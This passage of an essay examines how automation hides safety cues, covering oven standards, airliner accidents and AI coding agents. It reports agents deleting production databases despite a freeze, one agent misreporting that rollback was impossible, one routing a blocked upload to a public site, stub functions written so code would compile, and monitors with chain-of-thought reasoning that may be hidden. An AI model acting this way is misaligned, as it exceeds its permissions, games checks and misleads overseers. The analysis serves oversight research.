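- The controls on the appliance must take priority over remote commands.
- The appliance must have a stop switch that is easy to see and reach.

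The first requirement, an interlock, means that someone must go into the kitchen before the oven can be started remotely, where they may notice the tea towel. But the amendment does not require the remote-operation setting to expire after each use, so an owner could enable it on Monday, leave potatoes in the oven on Thursday and start the oven by accident that night. The set running time would then limit how long the potatoes cooked.

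On one KitchenAid range, a white light comes on when the range is ready for remote operation, according to KitchenAid's *Remote Indicator Light*. The light doesn't show whether anyone has sent a remote command, and only people in the kitchen can see it.

The US standard for household electric ranges, UL 858, is stricter about some hobs. A 2022 revision permits remote control of induction hobs that use a temperature sensor to regulate the heat. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2023), a testing company's summary, explains that a person must enable remote operation at the appliance and also switch on each cooking zone there, in two steps. After that, they can change the temperature remotely. If they turn the hob off remotely, it must confirm that it has received the command and carried it out. This confirmation, which the lock with the stuck bolt lacked, replaces the cue a cook gets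 from turning the knob and seeing the display go dark.

A 2025 revision covers remote updates to a range's safety software. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2025) explains that all heating must be off during the update and that the safety functions must still work afterwards. The owner must authorise updates but can do so once, when registering the range or downloading the app, so they may not know when a later update happens. A test immediately after an update could also miss a fault like the one in the Nest thermostats, which took two weeks to appear. Manufacturers have until August 2028 to comply.

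Rules for operating other ovens remotely are still being developed. UL's *Household Electric Cooking and Food Serving Appliances*, which covers countertop appliances such as toaster ovens, also addresses control from a phone or computer. IEC (2024) added requirements for remote operation of ovens to its international standard for cookers. The European version, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2026), is a draft forecast for publication in April 2027.

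### Home assistants built on language models

A home assistant built on a language model can take actions that nobody specifically programmed. If a resident says the living room is gloomy, the assistant might turn on the lamps, raise the blinds or do both, and it could respond differently to the same words the next day. If a blind opens at midnight, residents may therefore have no if-then rule that explains why.

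The lock and if-then studies tested fixed rules, so they can't show how often such an assistant would choose the wrong action. They do suggest that residents would find the assistant hard to predict, since Yarosh and Zave's participants struggled with a lock that always followed the same three rules.

An assistant that can answer questions might make mistakes easier to investigate. A resident who finds the garage open could ask why instead of searching through a list of rules. But the answer is useful only if it matches the commands the assistant sent, so the home should keep a separate record of them. Few residents may check it, though. Zhang and colleagues' tools could show participants how a suggested repair would have changed the home's past behaviour, but participants used this feature in only 9 of 100 sessions. Messages about every action would reach more people, but would soon cause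 alert fatigue if they included every lamp. It would make more sense to limit them to ovens, heaters and outside doors.

An interlock on the appliance works even if nobody understands the assistant. The IEC defines remote operation by where a command can come from, so the definition covers an assistant's command as well as a tap on a phone. Under the US rules for induction hobs, an assistant could not switch on a cold cooking zone, but it could still turn up the heat under a pan if someone had switched on the zone, enabled remote operation and left the kitchen.

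## Airliner automation that hides what it is doing

Airline pilots can miss what their automation is doing even though they sit within reach of the controls it operates. Aviation has the best evidence on how this happens, because flight recorders log the position of many controls second by second, and investigators can compare these recordings with what surviving pilots remember noticing.

### China Airlines Flight 006

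On February 19, 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP carrying 274 people was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet. The autopilot was steering and an autothrottle was setting engine power. In light turbulence the autothrottle reduced power, then restored it, but the outer engine on the right wing did not respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what followed in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

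With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move it. The autopilot could only use the control surfaces on the wings to hold the left wing down, and the captain's control wheel turned as it did so. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot had to apply more and more correction.

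| Time | Event | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | The right outer engine fails to respond | Centred | Almost level |
| 10:12:30 | The speed is steady at about 250 knots | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | The engine has stopped and the aircraft is slowing | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | The autopilot reaches its limit | 22.9° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | The aircraft is rolling slowly to the right | About 22.9° left | Level |
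| 10:14:33 | The speed has fallen to 225 knots | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | The captain disconnects the autopilot | 20° left | 64° right |

The captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster and regain speed. Within about four seconds the wheel had returned to the centre, which removed the only correction against the roll. The aircraft rolled over and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds, with its nose as much as 68° below the horizon. It entered cloud, and the pilots became so disoriented that they thought their attitude indicators, which show whether the aircraft is banked or pitched, had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud and he saw the horizon. Parts of the tail had broken off, and two people were seriously injured.

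The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. For almost three minutes the attitude indicator showed level wings or a slight left bank, and the heading changed by only about 4°. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign of the worsening problem was the control wheel, which the captain wasn't holding and didn't regularly look at.

### Norman's use of the accident

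Norman made Flight 006 the first case study in his argument that automation gives people too little feedback. He wrote that when the autopilot reached its limit, the crew did not have enough time to find the cause and act. The NTSB disagreed, considering more than three minutes ample. Its report shows that the captain had known about the engine failure throughout. The same engine on the same aircraft had lost power on two earlier flights, and those crews had dealt with it safely. The autopilot therefore hid how much correction the failure required, rather than the failure itself. This point is narrower, but it still supports Norman's argument.

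The last 50 seconds support him less. By then the attitude indicator, directly beside the airspeed indicator, showed a growing bank to the right. The captain was watching the airspeed so intently that he did not notice the bank until he disconnected the autopilot, and he then had to take over an aircraft that was already close to rolling over. Bainbridge had warned of much the same situation two years earlier. The NTSB thought the captain would probably have noticed the growing forces if he had flown by hand from the start, as his training recommended.

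Norman acknowledged that the crew could, in theory, have seen the wheel turn. He described another flight on which this cue did help, taken from a voluntary report filed in 1987. The second officer noticed that the fuel in one tank was falling although the engines were drawing from another. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, and then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right, which nobody had noticed earlier. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring out of one wing, and the autopilot had been compensating for the imbalance.

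While writing his paper, Norman took part in an informal re-creation of the fuel leak, run in a NASA flight simulator. The second officer again failed to notice the wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident. This suggests that a slowly moving control is easy to overlook, even for someone with reason to expect it, though a single trial can't show how often pilots would miss the cue.

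A warning could have made the wheel's position more noticeable, and Norman thought any competent programmer could write one for unusual wheel deflection. If the 747 had sounded an alert at 15°, for example, the captain would have heard it at least 38 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit. Norman thought it was harder to build automation that also gave sensible feedback about faults its designers had not foreseen.

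### Thrust levers that move and levers that stay still

Pilots control engine power with thrust levers. On Boeing airliners, the autothrottle moves the levers as the power changes, so pilots can see the change or feel it with a hand on the levers. On Airbus airliners with electronic flight controls, the levers normally stay in one notch while the system varies the power up to that notch's limit, so pilots have to read the actual power from a display.

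Moving levers preserve a cue from manual flying and match the engines' power when the pilot takes over. Fixed levers need no motors, and their position shows the limit the pilot has chosen. A pilot trained on one system may misread the other, because a motionless lever is normal on an Airbus, but on a Boeing it can mean that the autothrottle has stopped adjusting the power.

Throttle levers that move can also confuse a pilot. Code7700's *The Human to Engine Interface*, an article on a website for professional pilots, describes how the pilot of a Gulfstream IV business jet apparently switched the autothrottle on by mistake while landing. As the jet slowed on the runway, the autothrottle pushed the levers forward, and the pilot could no longer select reverse thrust to help it stop. The jet ran off the runway, but everyone survived. The NTSB blamed the crew for failing to recognise what had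 happened, but also cited the lack of an audible tone when the autothrottle engaged.

### Asiana Flight 214

The best-documented test of moving levers is the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, in San Francisco on July 6, 2013. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) describes it in detail, drawing on the NTSB's report. The pilot flying was an experienced captain still training on the 777. His instructor was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a third pilot was observing. The airport's electronic glide-path signal was out of service, so the pilots had to judge the descent partly by eye, and they were too high.

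To descend faster, the trainee selected an autopilot mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. He had recently set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below that, so the autopilot raised the nose and the thrust levers moved forward. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle.

Moving the levers put the autothrottle into "HOLD", a mode in which its motors disengage and the levers stay where the pilot leaves them. According to *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, by NTSB investigator Roger Cox, the mode was meant to let pilots adjust the power briefly by moving the levers, without having to switch the autothrottle off as they did on older Boeings. "HOLD" appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot, but none of the three noticed it. The trainee believed that the autothrottle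 would still maintain the approach speed of 137 knots.

The levers remained at idle for 70 seconds while the aircraft descended from 1,500 feet to 86 feet and slowed from 169 knots to 109. At 500 feet, where airlines require an approach to be stable, the speed was exactly right and the runway's guidance lights showed the aircraft only slightly high. These signs were misleading because the speed was falling quickly. The levers were a better guide because they were still at idle, with the engines turning at 24 percent instead of about 56 percent. Cox reports that none of the pilots could remember afterwards where the levers had been.

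The instructor pushed the levers forward 28 seconds after the speed dropped below 137 knots. Jet engines take several seconds to build power, and the aircraft struck a seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died.

### What the NTSB concluded about Flight 214

In *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the crew, who mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, failed to monitor the airspeed and abandoned the landing too late. The agency attributed the poor monitoring to the pilots' expectations, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It also listed two contributing factors, the complexity of the automatic systems and the inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training.

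In one example of the automation's complexity, the autothrottle's behavior depended on the flight directors, which display steering guidance to the pilots. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed if both flight directors had been off at the same time. Asiana's pilots usually turned both off for a visual approach and then turned one back on. On this flight the two were never off together, so the autothrottle stayed in HOLD mode.

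Many other 777 pilots did not know about HOLD's effect either. Cox writes that one Asiana instructor had come across it several times and taught it to his students, including the trainee on Flight 214. The airline never added the warning to its manuals or asked Boeing to clarify it. A pilot who believes the autothrottle always protects the speed has little reason to look at the levers, so better training might have made the cue they already provided more useful.

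AINonline's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777’s Autothrottle Design* (2014) reports that Asiana accepted that its pilots were partly to blame but said they had "inadequate" warning that the autothrottle had stopped maintaining speed. Boeing replied that the crew had "numerous cues", both visual and tactile. The cues existed, but three trained pilots missed them, and the NTSB's explanation of why supports part of Asiana's complaint. Both companies had a financial interest in where the blame fell.

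In AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*, Professor Meshkati described the pilots' interactions as a textbook example of cultural factors. The NTSB cited non-standard communication and inadequate supervision but did not list national culture as a cause.

### Artificial control feel

In a small aircraft with cables connecting the controls to the wings and tail, the pilot feels the force of the air. Hydraulic and electronic controls don't produce this feel as a by-product, so designers add springs or motors that push back against the pilot's hands. Pilots trim an aircraft by adjusting the controls so that it holds its speed without any push or pull. As a 777 slows below its trimmed speed, the pilot has to pull harder on the control column to keep the nose up.

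The trainee on Flight 214 did not trim the aircraft after he disconnected the autopilot. William Bramble, who studied the crew's performance for the NTSB, told a safety conference that this had deprived the trainee of "a salient tactile cue". Bramble reasoned that because the trainee was already pulling with a force of 15 or 20 pounds at the correct speed, an increase of a few pounds was harder to notice than it would have been from zero (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*).

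Bramble thought the trainee might have picked up the habit on the Airbus A320, which he had not needed to trim by hand. The 777's artificial feel was working, but it depended on trimming, a step he may have learned to leave out because the A320 automated it. The NTSB thought that with more practice at flying the 777 by hand, he would most likely have trimmed it properly and noticed the loss of speed.

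### Stick shakers and low-speed warnings

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The disturbed airflow can shake the aircraft before this happens, but the shaking may be weak or come too late. Many airliners therefore have a stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column when a stall is near. Pilots can feel the warning in their hands without looking at the right instrument.

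On Flight 214, a low-speed alert with a light and a sound came at 120 knots. The stick shaker started at 103 knots, when the aircraft was 39 feet above the water and about three seconds from the seawall. The NTSB explained that the low-speed alert was meant for cruising flight, where a crew has thousands of feet in which to recover. It recommended an alert that also accounted for the aircraft's height and its engines' response time. Such an alert would have to sound earlier near the ground without sounding needlessly during normal landings, when aircraft are also low and slow.

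The crew of Flight 006 said that the stick shaker never activated, although the recorder showed speeds below 100 knots during the dive and the 747's stalling speed was about 155 knots. The NTSB could not determine why the shaker would have failed to activate, or whether it had activated without the pilots noticing.

### Air France Flight 447 and unlinked sidesticks

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the investigation by the French agency BEA, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The flight computers rejected the faulty readings, disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The startled pilots had to fly by hand at once, whereas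 the 747's autopilot had kept working until it could no longer hold the aircraft level.

The pilot flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, then prevented a recovery by continuing to pull. According to AINonline's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012), the BEA found that the pilots had not recognised that this was slowing the aircraft. The stall warning sounded more than 70 times as the aircraft fell at up to 11,000 feet per minute, but the crew did not react. They may not have believed or understood the warning.

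The pilot may have kept pulling back because the flight director was displaying commands to do so, but the recorder had not stored those commands and the BEA had to reconstruct them. AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight* (2012) notes that the agency could explain most of the pilot's inputs but not all of them. A commentator in Code7700's *Case Study Air France 447* argued more definitely that the aircraft's design played a big role and that the flight director should have given more intuitive guidance.

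The accident also drew attention to the sidesticks, the small control sticks beside each Airbus pilot. The two sticks on an A330 are not linked, so when one pilot pulls, the other's stick does not move. On a 777, the two control columns move together, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing. Unlinked sidesticks are lighter and simpler, leave the space in front of the pilots clear, and prevent a jam in one from blocking the other. But a pilot has to look across the cockpit to see a colleague's inputs, or infer them from the aircraft's movement.

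With linked sticks, the other pilot on Flight 447 would have felt his stick move back. He might have learned from this why the aircraft was climbing and then stalling, but he would still have had to interpret the movement and intervene. Flight 214 shows that linked controls don't ensure that a pilot will do so. Shortly before the crash, the trainee pulled the column back and the speed fell further. The instructor's column moved too, but the instructor did not push the thrust levers forward until several seconds later.

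Some newer aircraft have electronically linked sidesticks. Sensors measure the movement of one stick and motors reproduce it in the other. The same motors can also supply artificial feel or act as a stick shaker. Each pilot can again feel the other's inputs without a heavy mechanical connection, but this cue now depends on software and motors, whereas a mechanical link works as long as it is intact.

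### Overheard radio traffic

Pilots also get safety cues as a by-product of controllers' radio exchanges with other aircraft, because every crew on the frequency can listen. A crew may hear that an aircraft ahead has met turbulence, or that the controller has cleared another aircraft to use the runway they are about to land on.

When controllers and pilots communicate by text message, pilots can reread an instruction, are less likely to mishear it, and don't have to wait for a gap on a busy frequency. But each message goes only to the aircraft concerned, so other crews lose a source of information about what is happening around them.

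During the dive of Flight 006, controllers in Oakland called the aircraft six times in 75 seconds and got no answer. Any other crew on the frequency could have heard them and realised that something was wrong. If the controllers had sent text messages, only they would have known that the crew wasn't answering. A cockpit display of nearby traffic can restore some of what pilots lose when text replaces voice, such as the positions of other aircraft, but it doesn't show that a controller is worried or that another crew has stopped replying.

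### Falling accident rates

Flying became much safer as airliners became more automated, despite how much automation can hide from pilots. Norman himself noted in 1989 that the fall in accident rates was closely correlated with the new technology, and that people usually thought the technology had caused it. After the Asiana investigation, Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said that automation had made flying safer overall, although WGBH's *NTSB* (2014) also quotes his warning that designers had created "opportunities for new error types".

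The correlation between more automation and fewer accidents is good evidence against the claim that automation has made flying more dangerous overall. It can't show how much of the improvement automation caused, because engines, weather forecasts, ground-proximity warnings and crew training improved over the same decades. It is also little evidence about how much feedback an autopilot should give pilots. If an autopilot prevents ten accidents and causes one by hiding a problem, accident rates will fall, but a more informative autopilot might have prevented the same ten without causing the other. If the added feedback were badly designed, however, nuisance alerts might distract pilots, and the autopilot might prevent fewer accidents.

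Comparing accident rates for different cockpit designs would not show which design is safer, because fatal accidents are too rare. The 777 had been in service for about 18 years before its first fatal accident, Flight 214. Boeing and Airbus aircraft also differ in much more than their levers and sticks, and airlines train their pilots differently.

Accident records also leave out most of the times pilots miss or ignore a cue. Lacagnina cites industry statistics showing that crews continue about 97 percent of unstable approaches to a landing, and nearly all end safely. Recordings from these flights could show how long pilots in different cockpits take to notice falling speed or unsuitable engine power. Simulators allow a more direct test, in which similar crews face the same fault with and without a particular cue. Norman was planning a formal experiment of this kind when he published his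 paper.

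## AI agents that write code and operate computers

A pilot can look at the control wheel even when the autopilot masks a fault, but someone who gives a task to an AI agent may see only their request and a summary of the result. In between, a language model sends a command to a tool, such as a database program, reads the output and chooses the next command, often dozens of times. The model receives the record counts and error messages that a person doing the task would have read on the screen.

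### Cleaning up a database

Suppose an employee of an online shop wants to delete about 40 test accounts from a database but makes a mistake that would also delete real customers' accounts.

| Safety cue | Working by hand | Using an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which system is open | The employee chooses the database and sees its name on the screen | The agent connects, perhaps with a password it found in a file |
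| How many records match | A search finds 12,000 accounts instead of 40 | The number goes to the agent and may not appear in its summary |
| Error messages | "Permission denied" makes the employee wonder who set the restriction, and why | The agent may try another route |
| Hesitation | The employee pauses before a deletion they can't undo | The deletion is one more command |
| Time and effort | An hour's work gives the employee several chances to notice the mistake | The agent may finish before the employee looks at the screen again |

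A person's own hesitation makes the cues that come from the machine more useful. An employee who has paid no attention to the database's name may hesitate just before pressing Enter and check it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which Claude, its AI model, tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check blocked the attempt. Most employees would have realised that a public website was no substitute for a private drive, or at least asked someone.

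Working by hand isn't safe either. A single typed command can delete a database in a second, and people confuse live systems with test systems. An agent can count the matching records before every deletion without getting bored. But the employee no longer learns about the database by working on it, much as the plant operators Bainbridge described learned less about a process once they stopped controlling it by hand.

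### Deleted databases and files

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose customers build apps by describing them. The agent deleted his live production database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that a "code and action freeze" was in force, and according to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them. Nothing blocked the deletion, so the freeze was evidently only an instruction too.

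When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked after database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence, because the model wrote the explanation afterwards to answer his question. If the explanation was accurate, the empty results were the cue that could have prevented the deletion. A person who expected thousands of records and found none would probably have checked the connection first. Neither report suggests that Lemkin saw the results in time.

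PulseAugur, a news aggregator, quotes a Replit blog post explaining that apps on the platform had until then used a single database for both development and live data. Lemkin had no separate test system, so any experiment with the data used real records, and the database's name could not have warned him of this.

The agent also wrongly reported that Lemkin could not restore the data by rolling back the database, but he recovered it himself. He told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statement if he had known better.

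Replit then separated the development and production databases. The change briefly confused at least one customer, who asked in a forum thread called *Development Database?* why that label had appeared above a database of live data. A label like this can be worse than none, because someone who believes it may feel free to experiment. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the production database but cannot modify the original. If the agent removes a column from the development database, the change can still reach the live one when the customer publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the customer's approval.

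PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its production database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent from Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted them with a single command to the hosting company, Railway. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explained that the agent had found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to reach an older API, where deletions took effect immediately. Someone deleting the data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

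Railway had built the website for people and the other route for scripts. A script normally runs commands that an engineer chose in advance, so it needs a delay less. An agent chooses commands as it goes and may delete something nobody planned to delete. The command took effect before anyone at PocketOS knew about it, so Crane could not have ignored a warning. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the route the agent had used.

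In July 2026 another developer lost a production database because Claude Opus 5 mistook it for a test database. Antipov (2026) writes in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. It's my fault': how an AI reported its mistake") that backups restored only part of the data. The relevant cue was again which system was open. Someone connecting by hand would have had to choose between the two databases, though people sometimes choose wrongly too.

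In a case from September 2026, the number of files involved could have revealed a coding agent's mistake. A developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software for analysing stock options, which included rebuilding a test environment. The environment contained Windows junctions, links that look like folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent followed the links and deleted the live files behind them. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, it deleted 48,218 files, or about 470 a second.

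A person clearing a small test folder by hand could easily have made the same mistake about the links, but might have wondered why the computer was still deleting files a minute later and stopped it with some files intact. This account comes from a single Reddit post that its writer has since deleted, so the details may be wrong.

Sometimes nobody is watching the agent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. If the report is right, nobody would have read even a clear warning on the screen.

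These cases don't show how often agents destroy data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells data-security products, and the count can't be turned into a failure rate without the number of tasks agents completed safely. A fair comparison with human work would also include the databases that people delete by hand.

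In these reports, the users made their mistakes well before the deletion, when they gave an agent access to live data or kept no separate backup. None of the reports describes a user who saw a clear warning just before the deletion and dismissed it.

### How people respond to permission prompts

With a permission prompt, an AI agent asks a person to approve an action before taking it. This designed signal can restore the moment of hesitation and the information about what is going to happen. Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that such prompts lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve.

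By August 2026 users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an earlier figure of 93 percent. If 97 percent of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Judging whether users are careful requires knowing how they respond to the dangerous commands.

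Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and fell to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The fall is consistent with alert fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why about 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may not have read the prompt or understood the command. Others may not have cared, because they had nothing to lose when working on someone else's project in a test environment. People working on their own live systems might be more careful.

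Anthropic tested auto mode on the same commands. Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.0 percent. Testers caught only six that it missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. In this experiment, at least, a person clicking through prompts added almost nothing. The company published the results to justify making auto mode the default, and gave little detail about the dangerous commands.

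Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This difference supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, and people working on riskier systems may have preferred to approve each step themselves. That would make manual approval look worse than it is.

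Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude presents before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code, and it arrives before the user has seen 50 other requests. However, people may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

Many users had already stopped seeing most prompts, so for them the classifier adds protection without removing a cue. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

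Auto mode can also hide near misses. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds another way to continue or asks the user. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If Claude finds another way without asking, a user who doesn't look at the details may never learn that it tried something dangerous. The autopilot on Flight 006 likewise hid how much correction the failed engine required. An interface could make blocked actions more noticeable, but that could add nuisance alerts.

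### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, found that people give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. New users approved every action automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, The Decoder reports. People who had used it for 750 sessions or more did so in over 40 percent, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions, according to the same notes.

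These users may be supervising better. They let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong, instead of approving hundreds of harmless commands. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai who uses auto mode for all his own coding, often with three or four sessions open at once. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks its work himself. Kai pays attention where a mistake would affect other people, but a company is likely to choose a sensible user for its customer story.

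The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks, because some interruptions may be replacing rejections. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by rejecting a prompt, but users who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt it. Experienced users also tend to attempt harder tasks, which probably go wrong more often. Anthropic cautions that some users who turn on automatic approval may simply be changing a default they dislike (text reproduced in The Greek Courier, 2026).

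Users also have to interrupt an agent in time. Half of all turns, the stretches of work between a user's messages, last less than about 45 seconds, so a user can easily watch them. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Interrupting works well for a mistake that develops slowly, such as a poor design, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was gone in nine seconds.

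Experienced users may thus supervise the quality of the work well and still be complacent about sudden, irreversible damage. Researchers could test this by repeating Anthropic's experiment with experienced users working on projects they care about. They would simulate a dangerous action partway through and record how many users stopped the agent before it finished.

### Reading a million lines of code

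A supervisor who tried to check everything an agent did would soon run out of time. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. One engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and the translation took 11 days, or about 48,700 lines of the original a day.

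The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all within the 11 days, working eight hours a day, Sumner would have had to read more than three lines a second. At an illustrative review rate of 400 lines an hour, an engineer would need about 2,520 hours, or 63 working weeks, to read the new code once. At 1,000 lines an hour, it would still take 25 weeks, not counting time to compare it with the original.

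Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for signs of trouble and changing their instructions when he found any. He also compared a lot of the new code with the old. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons the code might be wrong.

Sumner had asked for code that would compile, meaning that the computer could turn it into a program it can run. Claude replaced some difficult functions with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. It also began adding what Sumner called "suspiciously long" comments to explain its workarounds, and these comments were a by-product cue that something was wrong. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. If he had only banned long comments, the cue might have disappeared while the workarounds remained.

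Tests can replace much of the reading. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a different language from both the old and new versions, so Sumner could run the same tests on both. On one Linux system, the tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks, more than a person could have made by reading the code. Sumner did not merge the new code until every test passed on all platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were actually running.

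Yet the new version introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults that the old version did not have. All have since been fixed, but they show what even a very large set of tests can miss:

- One line both checked a result and added a file to a list. Rust leaves this kind of check out of the version that users receive, so the file was never added. In the developers' version everything worked.
- Claude had put in a temporary number for the size of a storage block. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the limit.

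A comment next to that temporary number marked it as a stand-in. Someone reading the line would probably have asked whether the real number had ever replaced it, but the tests never used enough filenames to reach the limit.

Translated code is also unusually easy to test, because the old program shows what the new one should do. When an agent writes something new, someone has to decide what correct behaviour is before anyone can test for it. If the same agent writes the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and his account covers only the faults that people have found so far.

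### Visible reasoning as a by-product cue

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text is a by-product cue, because the model writes it to work through the problem rather than to inform anyone. In the shop example, an employee who read "this looks like the test database" could stop the agent before it deleted anything. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading this text offers a chance to catch an AI system that intends to misbehave. They warn that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may not last.

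Engine noise stopped being a reliable cue once cars could move without a noisy engine, and something similar may be happening to the visible reasoning of AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models before release. Based on those tests, it reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor appear to be weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

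OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how the way companies build models affects their visible reasoning. Models that are better at predicting text, and some with newer internal designs, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can also make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. A model may therefore be able to write reasoning that hides what it is doing, unlike an engine, which cannot choose how it sounds. OpenAI describes its measurements as imperfect, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor in this way.

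An agent's reasoning, even when it is honest, is useful only if someone reads it, and an agent that works for 45 minutes produces far more text than most users will look at. Taylor and colleagues note that companies now commonly use another language model to review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. The cue then reaches that model rather than the user, and the model has to block the action or alert a person.

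### The records agents leave behind

Agents can also provide information that manual work may not. An employee who cleans up a database by hand may leave no record of what they typed or why. An agent's software can log every command and its output, and a diff shows which lines of a file have changed. In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outsider, kiriz, reconstructed the work on the Bun project from 6,755 time-stamped changes, compared with Sumner's own total of 6,778.

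Such records make it easier to find out what went wrong and sometimes to undo it. They can also help people supervise the agent while it works, if someone reads a diff before accepting it. But logging a deletion doesn't bring back the data, and an agent that can delete files may also be able to delete the records. In the case of the 48,218 files, the agent damaged the project's Git repository, which stored the history of every file, and the developer had no copy on another computer.

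## AI assistants that read, browse and buy for people

An assistant that reads email, browses the web or shops works on material from strangers, whereas an agent that edits code or clears out a database works mostly on its user's own files. Some of those strangers want to steal money. They often use phishing, which means posing as someone the recipient trusts in order to get a payment, a password or a click on a link. Phishing messages often contain small signs that something is wrong, which a person may miss if they never open the message.

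### One invoice, two routes

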